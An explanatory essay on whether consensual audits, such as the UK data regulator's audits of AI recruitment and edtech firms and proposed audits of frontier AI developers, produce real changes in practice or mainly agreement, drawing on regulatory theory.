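# Do consensual audits of AI developers change practice or just produce agreement?

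## What is a consensual audit, and what would count as a change in practice?

A consensual audit is one that the organisation agreed to and could legally have refused. The auditor examines how the organisation works, reports where it falls short of some standard and recommends changes. The organisation may or may not make those changes, since agreeing to the audit does not oblige it to follow the advice.

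Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have so far been willing to agree to recommendations and voluntary commitments. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, reports that the firms it audited, which make AI recruitment tools, rejected none of its 296 recommendations. In the United States, NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord on AI in September 2026. The six companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters dispatch in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) notes that the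 auditors have no deadline for finishing. It is unclear whether all this agreement changes what companies do, or whether agreement is most of what a consensual audit produces.

### The steps of an audit

An audit begins with a scope, the list of practices and systems the auditor will examine. In a consensual audit, the auditor and the company agree on it together. The ICO's guidance for organisations describes a scope that covers the areas of most interest to both and is recorded in a letter of engagement. The scope limits what the audit can find. If a company invites an auditor to look at staff training, the auditor will probably have nothing to report about how long the company keeps its data.

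The auditor then gets access to documents, systems and people to gather evidence. In the recruitment audits, the ICO's staff read policies and procedures, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and reviewed design documents, system specifications and management information. Under older, undated guidance, the ICO spends no more than three days on site and aims to issue a final report within 30 working days of the visit. The auditors therefore see a sample of the organisation's work at one moment, and the ICO described its recruitment findings as a "snapshot in time".

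A finding is a gap between what the auditor expected and what the auditor saw. The ICO's template for AI audits, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report*, has a results table in which each row lists an expected control, the organisation's departure from it, a recommendation, and a priority from urgent to low. In one of the recruitment audits, a company had built a large database of possible job candidates from networking sites and data vendors. Its privacy information promised to keep profiles for one year, but the year restarted whenever new information updated a profile, so the company kept most of the database indefinitely. Someone who read only the privacy information would not have noticed this. The auditors recommended that the company review its retention periods and stop keeping information indefinitely by restarting them.

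The organisation then checks the draft report for factual errors and responds to it. In the ICO's consensual audits, the organisation must accept, partially accept or reject each recommendation and fill in an action plan stating how it will act, when, and who is responsible, as the ICO explained in its overview of police audits for 2021 to 2022. The last step is a follow-up audit, in which the auditor checks whether the organisation took the agreed actions. According to the ICO's guidance, this happens about six months after the audit. In the recruitment programme, however, the ICO followed up only with organisations that had significant outstanding risks or areas of non-compliance.

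An audit is broader than an external evaluation, in which people outside the company test a particular AI model. An evaluator might try to get a model to help with a cyberattack and report how often it complied. An auditor would also want to know who in the company saw that result, whether they had the authority to delay the model's release, and what they did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It defines such auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an assessment of the companies' systems and practices against relevant standards. Under its proposal, auditors would have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff.

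They look at the whole organisation because a test of one component can mislead people about the rest. A model may pass its tests while the company guards it poorly against theft, and a model that the company never releases can still do harm when used internally. The White House says the six companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could describe either an audit or a series of external evaluations.

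### Consent and compulsion

A compelled audit is one required by a law, a regulator's notice or a settlement order. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 provides for both compelled and consensual audits. The Information Commission took over the ICO's role and powers, including these audit powers, on 30 September 2026 (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

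Section 129, in *Part 5 The Information Commissioner* (2018), allows the regulator to assess whether an organisation follows "good practice in the processing of personal data", if the organisation agrees. The organisation can be a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. The regulator must tell the organisation the results, but the section does not require the organisation to act on them.

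Under *Data Protection Act 2018, Section 146* (2018), the regulator can instead serve an assessment notice, and here the yardstick is compliance with data protection law. The notice can require the organisation to let the regulator's staff:

- enter specified premises and watch the processing of personal data there;
- inspect and copy documents, and examine equipment;
- interview people who handle the data, provided those people are willing.

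Since February 2026 a notice can also require the organisation to commission and pay for a report from a person the regulator has approved. The organisation can appeal, and except in urgent cases it need not comply until the appeal is over.

The ICO's *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, shows how compelled audits differ from consensual ones. The ICO released it, with parts withheld, after a request for its audit manuals (ICO's *IC-319420-D2L4*, 2024, a disclosure-log entry dated 13 September 2024). Assessment notices, which compel an audit, go to organisations whose use of data carries high risks or who repeatedly fail to conform, usually after complaints or an investigation. The manual warns that staff at these organisations may be more guarded in interviews and may bring note-takers or lawyers. It also advises auditors to consider removing the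 column in which an organisation accepts or rejects each recommendation, because there may be no benefit in letting it reject the regulator's settled opinion. An acceptance rate, the share of an auditor's recommendations that the organisation says it agrees with, is therefore partly a product of the consensual format, and some compelled audits will not have one to compare.

The manual also sets stricter requirements for follow-up. If a compelled audit uncovers serious breaches but the organisation accepts every recommendation, the ICO can offer it a period of monitored compliance instead of formal enforcement. The organisation submits evidence for each recommendation at agreed intervals. The auditors either confirm that the action is complete or explain why the evidence falls short, and the ICO can still enforce if progress stalls. However, the manual reserves enforcement for unresolved recommendations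 that show a direct breach of the law rather than a lapse in good practice. Many recommendations made under section 129 may therefore be unenforceable.

The line between consent and compulsion is less sharp than the two sections suggest. The manual describes an organisation that had already agreed to a consensual audit when the ICO served it with a notice because of the risks and the number of people affected. A company that consents to an ICO audit knows that the regulator can also compel one. A private auditor generally has no such power, and the company that hires one can negotiate the terms or refuse the audit. Brundage and colleagues observe that frontier developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on their non-public information.

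### Five rungs of evidence

"The audit worked" can mean any of five things, each a higher standard than the last: the organisation accepted the recommendation, it reported the action done, the auditor checked that it was done, the outcome improved, or the improvement lasted. The strength of the evidence differs a good deal among them. An outcome is the thing the audit is meant to improve, such as injuries, pollution, error rates or security failures, as distinct from paperwork.

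For the company with the ever-renewing database, acceptance would be a tick in a column of the action plan. The company might then report the action done by sending the ICO a new retention policy. An auditor would have to check the database to see whether old profiles were actually disappearing. The outcome would be the number of people whose details the company held for longer than it had told them it would. Somebody would need to count again a year or two later, perhaps after the company had changed its software or data vendor, to learn whether the improvement lasted.

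The table uses made-up figures to show how many of 100 recommendations might reach each step of the ladder. The figures are not estimates for any real audit.

| Rung | Where the evidence comes from | Recommendations remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The organisation's reply to the report | 98 |
| Reported done | The organisation's own progress report | 80 |
| Checked as done | The auditor's inspection of records and systems | 60 |
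| Outcome improved | A measure of errors, injuries or other harm | 30 |
| Improvement lasted | The same measure two years later | 20 |

The count falls for a different reason each time. Eighteen accepted recommendations are still waiting for money or staff when the deadline passes. In 20 more cases, the firm has written a procedure and closed the item, but the auditor finds people working as they did before. Sociologists call this gap between formal policy and daily practice decoupling. Thirty changes are real but don't improve the outcome, as when a firm retrains employees who weren't making the errors. Ten improvements fade after the manager who pushed for them leaves.

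The firm in this example could truthfully announce an acceptance rate of 98%. Its implementation rate, the share of recommendations carried out by a stated date, is 80% by its own report and 60% by the auditor's check, so the rate means little unless readers know who measured it. Even the auditor's figure depends on the auditor's honesty, which a back-check, an independent repeat of part of the auditor's work, can test.

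Results are harder to interpret when the auditor checks only some of the actions. Suppose a firm reports 80 actions done, and the auditor has time to check only 20 and finds 18 in place. That is 90% of the actions checked. The other 60 have not failed, but nobody outside the firm has confirmed them. If the auditor picked the 20 because they carried the greatest risk, the 90% may not hold for the rest, because the firm may have given those less attention.

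Recommendations also differ in importance. The ICO reserves its urgent rating for "clear and immediate risks" to an organisation's ability to comply with the law, and uses its low rating for refinements to existing controls. A firm could complete 60 low-priority recommendations, leave four urgent ones undone and still report a high total.

### Why before and after is not enough

Measuring the effect of audits requires a comparison group of similar firms that were not audited, because firms also change for other reasons. A customer may demand better security, a new law may come into force, or a software supplier may fix a fault. Suppose that data breaches fall from ten a year to six at a group of audited firms, and from ten to seven at similar unaudited firms over the same period. Breaches at the audited firms would probably have fallen by three without the audits, so the audits prevented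 at most one breach a year.

The same difficulty affects the lower rungs. In the ICO's template, the low-priority rating includes recommendations that the organisation see "existing plans through to completion". A firm that carries out such a recommendation has done what it already meant to do. The audit may have kept the plan from slipping, but a count of completed actions cannot distinguish plans the firm already had from changes the auditor persuaded it to make.

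Choosing the comparison group is the hard part because organisations that volunteer for an audit may differ from those that do not, which distorts the comparison (a selection effect). The ICO's guidance describes its audits as most suited to larger organisations that understand the basics of the law and already have some policies and procedures. Such firms might well have improved faster than others even without an audit. The bias can also run the other way. A firm that is already careful has little room to improve, so auditing it will look ineffective compared with auditing a careless firm. Firms that refuse audits rarely supply the records needed to check which way the bias runs.

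Comparing firms that consented with firms that received a notice is no better. Notices tend to follow complaints and other signs of trouble, and an organisation picked out at its worst moment will often do somewhat better the next year whether or not anyone intervenes.

The cleanest remedy is a lottery among volunteers. If 200 firms ask for an audit and the auditor can manage only 100 this year, the auditor can choose those 100 at random, and researchers can compare them with the firms still waiting. Both groups volunteered, so willingness cannot explain a difference between them. Without a lottery, researchers can match audited firms with unaudited ones of similar size, trade and past record, but this reduces only the differences they can measure. Researchers cannot learn much from either method with only six AI companies, so most of the evidence on how consensual audits perform has to come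 from industries with hundreds or thousands of audited sites.

The cooperative view of consensual audits is that people speak more openly to an auditor they have invited and are more willing to follow advice they helped shape. This fits the ICO's description of auditing as "constructive" and "participative". The sceptical view is that firms agree because agreeing requires little of them, and that an audit nobody can enforce becomes what Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing of AI companies, call a "checkbox exercise".

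## Did firms audited by the UK data regulator do what they agreed to?

The ICO published how many recommendations AI recruitment firms accepted after its audits, but not how many they completed, so those audits don't show whether the firms did what they agreed to. There is more evidence on police forces and other criminal justice agencies, which the ICO also audited. When it went back to some of them, usually six to 12 months later, 55% of the urgent recommendations they had accepted were still unfinished.

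The table sets out four sets of ICO audits. The first three were consensual, and the fourth was compelled.

| Audited organisations | Recommendations | Accepted | What is known about completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and criminal justice, 2020 to 2023 | 1,075 | 83%, plus 14% in part | 55% of accepted urgent recommendations unfinished at follow-up |
| AI recruitment firms, 2023 to 2024 | 296 | 97%, plus 3% in part | Some firms had done work "towards" implementation |
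| Education technology firms, 2024 to 2025 | 596 | 98% | The ICO was still working with 12 of 28 firms in 2026 |
| Department for Education, 2020 | 139 | 100% | The department was still closing actions in 2025 |

### AI recruitment firms

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO audited companies that make AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. Its auditors reviewed the same ten areas at each company, from staff training to bias testing, to identify common problems. They left out tools that use generative AI, such as chatbots, so we can learn little from the results about the products frontier developers are best known for.

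The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations and partially accepted the other 3%, or about nine. In the opening summary of its report, the ICO wrote that they had accepted all of them. The difference is small, but a reader of the summary would not learn that firms had reservations about any recommendations.

Companies could meet some of the recommendations by writing a new document, but had to change their product to meet others. Several companies guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to test their tools for bias. The ICO recommended that these companies identify a lawful basis for handling such sensitive data, and that they use accurate, lawfully collected information instead of guesses. A company could state its lawful basis in a paragraph of its privacy policy. To replace the guesses, it would probably have to ask candidates for their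 gender and ethnicity and rebuild its bias test around their answers.

A company that wrote the paragraph and kept the guesses could go on discriminating without knowing it. Many of the firms applied the "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. In a made-up example, a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women from equal numbers of each. The ratio is 70%, so the tool fails. If the company guesses the wrong sex for a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women, the people it labels as men have a selection rate of 47%, and those it labels as women have a rate of 38%. The ratio is now 81% and the tool passes, although it has selected the same people. An auditor checking whether bias had fallen would need better data than the company had.

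The firms that gave feedback rated the audits highly. They gave them 9.7 out of 10 for improving their understanding of the privacy risks in their tools, and 9.3 both for improving their understanding of the law and for raising awareness among senior leaders. The lowest score, 9.0, was for helping them to reduce the risks. One firm said the audit "definitely prompted us to consider" its data protection impact assessments, which are written assessments of the risks a project poses to people's privacy. These answers are some evidence that the firms learned something. However, the firms were answering a regulator that can investigate them, and a firm can understand a risk without fixing it.

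The ICO followed up with the firms that still had serious problems, reviewed their progress and evidence, and confirmed that they "had undertaken work towards implementing the recommendations". This review makes the finding more reliable than the firms' own word. But "work towards" could describe a half-written policy or a new system a week from launch, and the ICO did not count how many recommendations had reached either stage. The follow-up also covered only some firms, so it can't give an implementation rate for the whole group.

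### Police forces and criminal justice agencies

The ICO (2023) published much more about its audits of 16 police forces and criminal justice agencies in England and Wales, which ran from October 2020 to March 2023. Each audit covered up to three areas, such as records management or staff training.

These organisations were somewhat less willing to accept recommendations than the AI firms. They rejected 35 of the 1,075 recommendations and accepted 156 only in part. The ICO told them they could reject its lower-priority recommendations and accept the risk, although this could count against them if they later had a data breach. It rated 89 of the recommendations as urgent and 654 as high priority.

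At follow-up, each organisation marked every agreed action as complete, in progress or not started. It sent documents to support what it had done about the urgent and high-priority recommendations, but only a commentary on the medium and low-priority ones, which made up about 31% of the total across the 16 audits. The completion figures therefore include some actions that the ICO had not checked against documents. The original audits also included interviews to find out how policies worked in practice, but the ICO describes no new interviews at follow-up, so an organisation that had written a good policy and then ignored it might have passed.

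Even so, the organisations still had many agreed actions to complete. Records management had the lowest share of completed actions, at 48%, so the organisations must have completed roughly half or more of their agreed actions overall. They completed no more than 45% of the urgent recommendations, so they seem to have done worst on the ones that mattered most. The ICO warned that delay in completing these "represents a significant risk".

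Part of the reason is that the important jobs were big. UK law requires each organisation to keep a record of processing activities, which lists the personal data it handles, why it handles the data and who receives it. More than 90% of the audited organisations had an inadequate record or none. To write one, staff must trace how data moves through every department and out to other bodies. Many organisations had not finished their record at follow-up, which held up other work. Without it, an organisation could not be sure that its privacy notices were accurate, or that a written agreement covered all the data it routinely shared. Other unfinished work included checking that staff had read key policies and finding enough resources for the data protection officer, who monitors whether the organisation follows the law.

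The sample behind the 55% is small. The ICO mentions nine follow-up audits in its introduction, but later says it completed seven between November 2021 and December 2022. Seven follow-ups would have covered about 39 of the 89 urgent recommendations, and nine about 50, if the recommendations were spread evenly across the 16 organisations. A few slow organisations could therefore have moved the result by many percentage points. In a smaller slip, the report's counts of accepted, partially accepted and rejected recommendations add up to 1,076, one more than the ICO says it made.

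The ICO described the unfinished 55% as still in progress, and some organisations may have agreed deadlines that fell after the follow-up. Only a second check could distinguish slow work from stalled work.

It is hard to know how far the result applies to AI companies. A police force has old paper files, many departments and a budget that somebody else sets, while a recruitment software firm with one main database could probably map its data in weeks. But a firm that sells access to candidate profiles may lose income if it follows the ICO's advice, whereas a police force earns nothing from the data it is told to delete. The police audits do show that organisations can accept most recommendations and still be slow to complete them, even when they are public bodies that enforce the law.

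### Education technology firms

The ICO's audits of education technology (edtech) companies repeated the pattern of the recruitment audits on a larger scale. *Edtech examined*, which the ICO published on 24 June 2026, covers its 2024 and 2025 audits of 28 providers whose products are widely used in UK schools. The providers accepted 98% of the ICO's 596 recommendations, according to Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*.

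The audits were useful at least for revealing problems that some firms had not noticed. Freeths' *The ICO's EdTech audit*, a law firm's summary, reports that almost 70% of the providers used children's data for their own purposes, such as developing products or training AI, without recognising that this made them legally responsible for that use. They had thought they were only handling data on a school's behalf. Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection* reports that some providers learned only during the audit that their subcontractors' terms allowed the subcontractors to keep children's information for AI training.

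To fix such a problem, a provider whose subcontractor may keep children's data has to renegotiate the contract or find another supplier. The law firm Mills & Reeve noted that the ICO also wanted providers to turn off non-core functions and data uses by default, which means changing the product. A promise to give schools fuller information is easier to keep, because the provider could do so by rewriting a web page.

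Accounts of the audits do not always distinguish accepting a recommendation from carrying it out. The news site DIGIT wrote that providers had "accepted and put actions in place to address" 98% of the recommendations, which many readers would take to mean the work was done. Government Technology wrote that providers accepted the recommendations and agreed to take remedial action. The ICO's recruitment report used a phrase similar to DIGIT's, "accepted, and actions set", for the stage at which a firm has written down what it intends to do but may not have done it.

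Freeths reports that the ICO is continuing to work with 12 of the 28 providers for up to 12 months to make sure they carry out the improvements. This arrangement is firmer than the one in the recruitment report because it covers a stated number of firms, has a time limit and aims at completion. It also means that in mid-2026, at least six months after the last audit, 43% of the group still had enough to do for the ICO to keep watching them. The other 16 firms may have satisfied the ICO, or their remaining problems may have been minor.

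Schools can't check for themselves whether the providers did what they agreed to, because the ICO has not named them and gave each firm its report in confidence. ICO's *IC-393131-T1Y4* (2025), a disclosure-log entry, records that in June 2025 the ICO withheld the names of the edtech companies it had audited in 2024, and the outcomes, from someone who had asked for them. Jen Persson, who runs the children's privacy group Defend Digital Me, told Schools Week that schools would be "none the wiser" about which products had broken the law before the audits. A school choosing between two products cannot favour the one that fixed its faults, so the firm gains no sales from fixing them.

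Anonymity may have helped the ICO recruit volunteers and made the firms' staff more candid. The British Educational Suppliers Association, the industry's trade body, told Schools Week that the sector had a "strong willingness" to be open and to act where improvements were needed. The ICO could keep both benefits and still publish the number of recommendations the group had completed after a year, without naming any firm.

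The ICO does name some other organisations that agree to audits. Its *East Surrey College* (2025) is a public entry for a consensual follow-up audit of a further education college. Anyone worried about how the college handles data can see that the ICO audited it again, and can ask the college about the findings. Parents whose children use one of the 28 edtech products have no such entry to start from.

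### How long change can take

The Department for Education (DfE), the ministry responsible for schools in England, provides a longer record. The ICO compelled it to undergo an audit in February and March 2020. The auditors found that the department did not prioritise data protection, which had severely affected its ability to comply with the law. More than 60% of their recommendations were urgent or high priority. The department accepted all the recommendations, and the ICO said it would take enforcement action if progress fell behind an agreed schedule.

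DfE later reported in its *Data Protection ICO Audit Closure Summary* that it had linked its record of processing activities, a document the police forces had trouble with, to its register of information assets. Staff could then update both in one place, and its data protection office could find gaps and follow them up. Although this is DfE's own account, it describes a change in how people work that an outsider could ask to see. The published results for private firms lack this kind of detail.

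Thirteen of the recommendations concerned information rights, such as people's right to see the data an organisation holds about them. The ICO had called the department's system for handling requests under these rights ineffective. About five years after the audit, the DfE announced in its *Data Protection ICO Audit Closure Summary 2025 update* (2025) that it would close an action on information rights and treat further work as "business as usual". According to the DfE, the ICO had formally reprimanded the department in November 2022.

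This history makes the police result look a little less bleak, since work that is unfinished after six to 12 months may be finished later. It also shows the limits of a single early follow-up for large changes: if the ICO had checked the department only once, after a year, nobody would have known whether the rest of the work was ever done. The 100% acceptance rate in a compelled audit suggests that near-universal acceptance is weak evidence of an organisation's willingness to change.

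### Ten AI developers and their commitments

The ICO has also obtained promises from the largest AI companies, but through supervision rather than audits. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, describes a programme set up in 2025 to supervise developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie many AI products. The ICO chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, share of the UK market and use of higher-risk training data. In October 2026 it announced that ten had "made, or committed to make" changes. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

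The eleventh company was Elon Musk's xAI. The ICO paused its work with xAI after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok. The ten-out-of-ten result is therefore partly a selection effect, because it excludes the company in the most serious trouble.

"Made, or committed to make" also covers both finished work and promises. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives an example of each. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for non-users whose data it may hold, to explain why it processes personal data at each stage of developing a model. Apple has said it will update its privacy documents to cover the purposes of its training data and the filters it uses to exclude some material. Because the ICO named the companies, the public can read Anthropic's policy and see whether Apple's documents change, but cannot make the same checks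 for the edtech audits.

Both examples concern what the companies tell people about their data. The other changes the ICO listed, which include stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards, could change practice more. But the ICO acknowledges that current methods of training foundation models make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, so a developer could keep every promise it made to the ICO and still have trouble complying. The ICO has raised this problem with the government.

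The ICO says it is monitoring the developers' progress against their commitments, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). It made a similar arrangement with Meta when the company launched its Muse AI product in the UK. ICO chief executive Paul Arnold said in the regulator's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta had committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The scheme would let the ICO examine the technology and users' experience and feedback as the product develops. Regular reports could reveal problems that a single audit would miss, particularly in a product that changes every few weeks. The statement gives no dates for the reports and does not commit to publishing them, so outsiders may learn no more about Meta's progress than they have about the edtech firms'.

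### Engagement or enforcement

The ICO argues that working with companies gets results. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that engagement with the developers had "secured real commitments" that would help people understand and control how companies use their data. In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (January 2026), the ICO says its engagement led to changes in generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. Some of these changes improved transparency and security, and others stopped companies from processing data until they could meet their legal obligations.

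Those pauses are the best evidence for the ICO's approach, because a company that stops processing people's data has changed what it does and has probably given up something of value. But the evidence comes from the ICO's own favourable account of its work, and in these cases the ICO told companies about specific legal obligations, which differs from a general audit of good practice. The companies also knew that the ICO could open an investigation, as it later did with xAI, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from cooperation and how much from the threat of investigation.

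Critics believe that the threat has become too weak. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (June 2026) reported that the ICO faced possible legal action over accusations that it had ignored thousands of data protection complaints. Critics compared its new system for sorting complaints to a "digital bin". Persson made a related point about schools, saying that children were "paying the price" for a lack of technology standards and enforcement.

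The dispute over complaints matters for audits because the ICO usually compels an audit after complaints or an investigation. If it looks into fewer complaints, it may notice fewer of the organisations it ought to compel, and a firm that neglects its action plan has less reason to expect trouble. In its account of the police audits, the ICO said only that the Information Commissioner "would consider" using formal powers if the lack of progress worried it, and that slow progress "could potentially influence" a decision on enforcement if the organisation later suffered a breach. An organisation that did nothing and had no breach might reasonably have expected no penalty.

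The critics have not shown that more enforcement would have led the audited firms to complete more of the ICO's recommendations. Firms that expected punishment might have refused to volunteer, and the ICO would then have had to find their problems some other way. The ICO has not shown the opposite either, since it has published no comparison with similar firms it did not audit. If the 12 months of its work with the 12 edtech providers began when the report came out, that work will end by the middle of 2027. The ICO could then publish how many of the recommendations those firms completed and how many of the completed ones its staff checked.

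## Why would a firm accept every recommendation?

A firm might accept every recommendation because it intends to carry them all out, as the cooperative account suggests, or because accepting requires almost nothing of it, as the sceptical account suggests. We would expect acceptance rates near 100% under either account, so the rates the ICO published cannot show which is right. The accounts differ over what firms do after they accept.

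### The sceptical account

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan introduced the theory of decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many policies, job titles and departments because outsiders expect them. An organisation with these features looks competent and attracts money and support more easily, whether or not they improve its work.

The features can even hinder the work. A general rule may fit a particular case badly or conflict with another rule. Enforcing every rule strictly would mostly produce a record of managers' own failures, so managers keep the policy on paper and let staff do the job in whatever way works. This gives managers a reason to avoid close inspection and to turn any inspection they can't avoid into a ceremony. Meyer and Rowan observed that outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies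 tend to accept an organisation's credentials at face value. In an audit of this kind, the auditor recommends a better policy, the firm agrees to write one, and both can report success without anyone having looked at how staff work.

This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence such ceremonies create is "in no way fraudulent", because people who commit themselves in public often work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge an organisation's output, as with schools, and less where customers can inspect the product, as with cars. An AI recruitment tool is probably closer to a school, because an employer can see whom it shortlisted but not whether it passed over better candidates.

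The accounting scholar Michael Power applied a similar suspicion to auditing itself in *The Audit Society* (1999). He traced the growth of audits to political demands for accountability, and argued that the public expects more of audits than they can deliver. In his account, auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems are meant to control. For example, an auditor might confirm that an AI company has a sign-off procedure for new models without asking whether anyone has ever refused to sign. The company then has a reason to perfect the procedure, because that is what the auditor will see. The result can be ritual compliance, in which a firm goes through the steps of an audit without making the changes the audit was meant to produce.

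In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power later addressed his critics' objections that he relied too much on British examples, tended to pick cases where audit had already had the effects he described, and had no theory of the mechanism behind those effects. The second objection matters most here, because a collection of failed audits cannot show how often audits fail. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, he added that theories of symbolic adoption explain why organisations take up practices of doubtful value better than they explain why those practices persist and spread. The sceptical account therefore describes how an audit could produce only agreement, but it does not establish that most audits do.

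### How the format encourages agreement

Three ordinary features of a consensual audit push the acceptance rate up, even when everyone involved is honest.

The firm helps set the audit's scope, so it can steer the auditor away from the practices it least wants to change. If the auditor doesn't examine those practices, it won't make recommendations about them that the firm would want to reject.

The firm also sees the findings in draft. Suppose an auditor drafts 20 recommendations. The firm shows that two rest on factual errors, so the auditor drops them, and it persuades the auditor to soften three more from "stop" to "review". It then accepts all 18 that remain. The published acceptance rate is 100%, although the firm objected to a quarter of the original list, because the rate leaves out objections settled before publication. Some of those objections may have improved the report by correcting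 the auditor's misunderstandings of the system.

Finally, many recommendations can be met by producing a document. A firm can agree to write a policy, record a decision or review a procedure without knowing what it will have to change, and it can complete a review by deciding that nothing needs to change. It would find it much harder to accept a recommendation that specified a large change, such as deleting half its database.

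The firm also has little to gain from refusing. A refusal may irritate a regulator it will deal with again, and will look bad if something later goes wrong. If the firm accepts and then does nothing, it faces trouble only later, and only if somebody checks.

### The cooperative account

The first argument for cooperation is that conflict is wasteful. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes two pollution cases in California. In one, a manufacturer persuaded the local agency to let it switch to a thicker oil instead of installing a scrubber, the pollution control device the law required. The switch cut emissions by more than the scrubber would have and saved the firm millions of dollars. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule in court, lost several years of modernisation, and then installed the smallest scrubber it legally could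 and ran it at minimal efficiency.

Scholz used these cases to build an illustrative game between a firm and an agency. Each cell in the table gives the firm's annual cost and the pollution removed.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

If the two met only once, the firm would save $1 million by evading and the agency would remove 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other did. So they would end up in the bottom right cell, although both would prefer the top left.

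The agency and the firm can reach the top left if they expect to keep dealing with each other. The agency starts out flexible and then copies the firm's last move, a strategy known as tit for tat. A firm that evades this year saves $1 million, but if it complies again next year, it will face a strict agency and pay $4 million instead of $2 million. Cheating therefore pays only if the firm values a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today. Scholz estimated that an average industrial company would value it at about 80 cents, so the company should cooperate out of self-interest alone.

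However, this result depends on the agency finding out what the firm did. Scholz calculated that if this takes two years instead of one, the future dollar is worth only 64 cents to the firm. By the same calculation, it is worth 41 cents after four years, and the firm does better by cheating. If the agency never finds out, the firm has "every incentive to cheat". A consensual audit with no follow-up is close to that case.

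Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, reached a similar strategy from a richer view of why firms obey. The regulator tries persuasion first, escalates if the firm does not respond, and becomes forgiving again once the firm reforms. They drew these responses as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, where most cases stay. Above it are warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and, at the top, its permanent loss. The middle steps matter because a regulator that can punish a television station only by taking it off the air will almost never dare to do so, and the station knows this.

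Persuasion comes first because many managers care about more than money. In his fieldwork on nursing homes, Braithwaite watched managers do costly things they thought right for their residents, even when they faced almost no legal risk for doing nothing. When inspectors treated such managers as cheats, the managers resented it and became less willing to regulate themselves. Braithwaite's data showed that conscientious managers exist, but not how common they are.

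Trust also helps inspectors learn more. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, friendly persuaders get more information than tough enforcers. Safety directors at coal mines would take an inspector aside, describe a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on it. If auditors get their recommendations this way, a high acceptance rate makes sense, because somebody inside the firm already wanted the change.

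Firms may also welcome advice because they did not know they had a problem, as with the edtech providers that had misunderstood their responsibility for children's data. Scholz's *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (1997) argued that busy managers deal with whatever seems most pressing and let other risks grow. In his research on workplaces, injuries fell after safety inspections that led to penalties, but the size of the penalty made little difference. He attributed this to the inspections drawing managers' attention to dangers they had overlooked and would want to fix.

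None of these writers thought persuasion was enough without sanctions. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that firms bent on profit would exploit a regulator that only persuaded, and that persuasion would fail with them in a one-off encounter. Scholz cited Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and 75% would obey if they believed the government would punish that 5%. The figures are one administrator's impression, but they illustrate why a regulator might need to punish a few firms to keep the rest cooperating.

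A study of 96 Australian regulators, which Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, found a group of agencies with enormous powers that they hardly ever used. It could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others. Some scholars would still put the threat of punishment first. Rechtschaffen (2000), writing about environmental law, proposed a system that rests on deterrence but gives firms more help to comply and requires them to disclose more. Both sides want regulators to be able to punish, and they disagree mostly about how a regulator should begin. A private auditor who can only recommend starts with persuasion and cannot escalate, so any further pressure has to come from a regulator, a customer or bad publicity.

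### What each account predicts

If the sceptics are right, we would expect audited firms to finish the paperwork quickly but leave costly product changes undone. The auditor would find much less progress than the firms reported, and outcomes would be no better than at similar unaudited firms. Firms would also resist a wider audit, or a visit to watch staff at work, more than they resist the recommendations.

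If the cooperative account is right, we should see firms make expensive changes as well as cheap ones, especially where they had broken a rule through ignorance, and tell auditors about problems the auditors had not found. Firms should also complete more of the recommendations each time the auditor returns, and complete the fewest where the auditor cannot increase the pressure on a firm that stalls.

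The slow progress on urgent recommendations in the ICO's police audits fits either account. A sceptic would expect it, but a willing organisation might also be slow if those recommendations required the most work.

### When does carrying out a recommendation pay?

A simple condition shows where the accounts disagree. A firm that weighs only costs and benefits will carry out a recommendation when

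k < b + p × s

where k is the cost of the change, b is the benefit to the firm, p is the chance that somebody catches and penalises it for not making the change, and s is the size of the penalty. Suppose the change costs £200,000, saves the firm £50,000 through fewer mistakes, and carries a penalty of £1 million if the firm neglects it. The firm is £150,000 short of breaking even, so it acts only if p is greater than 150,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.15.

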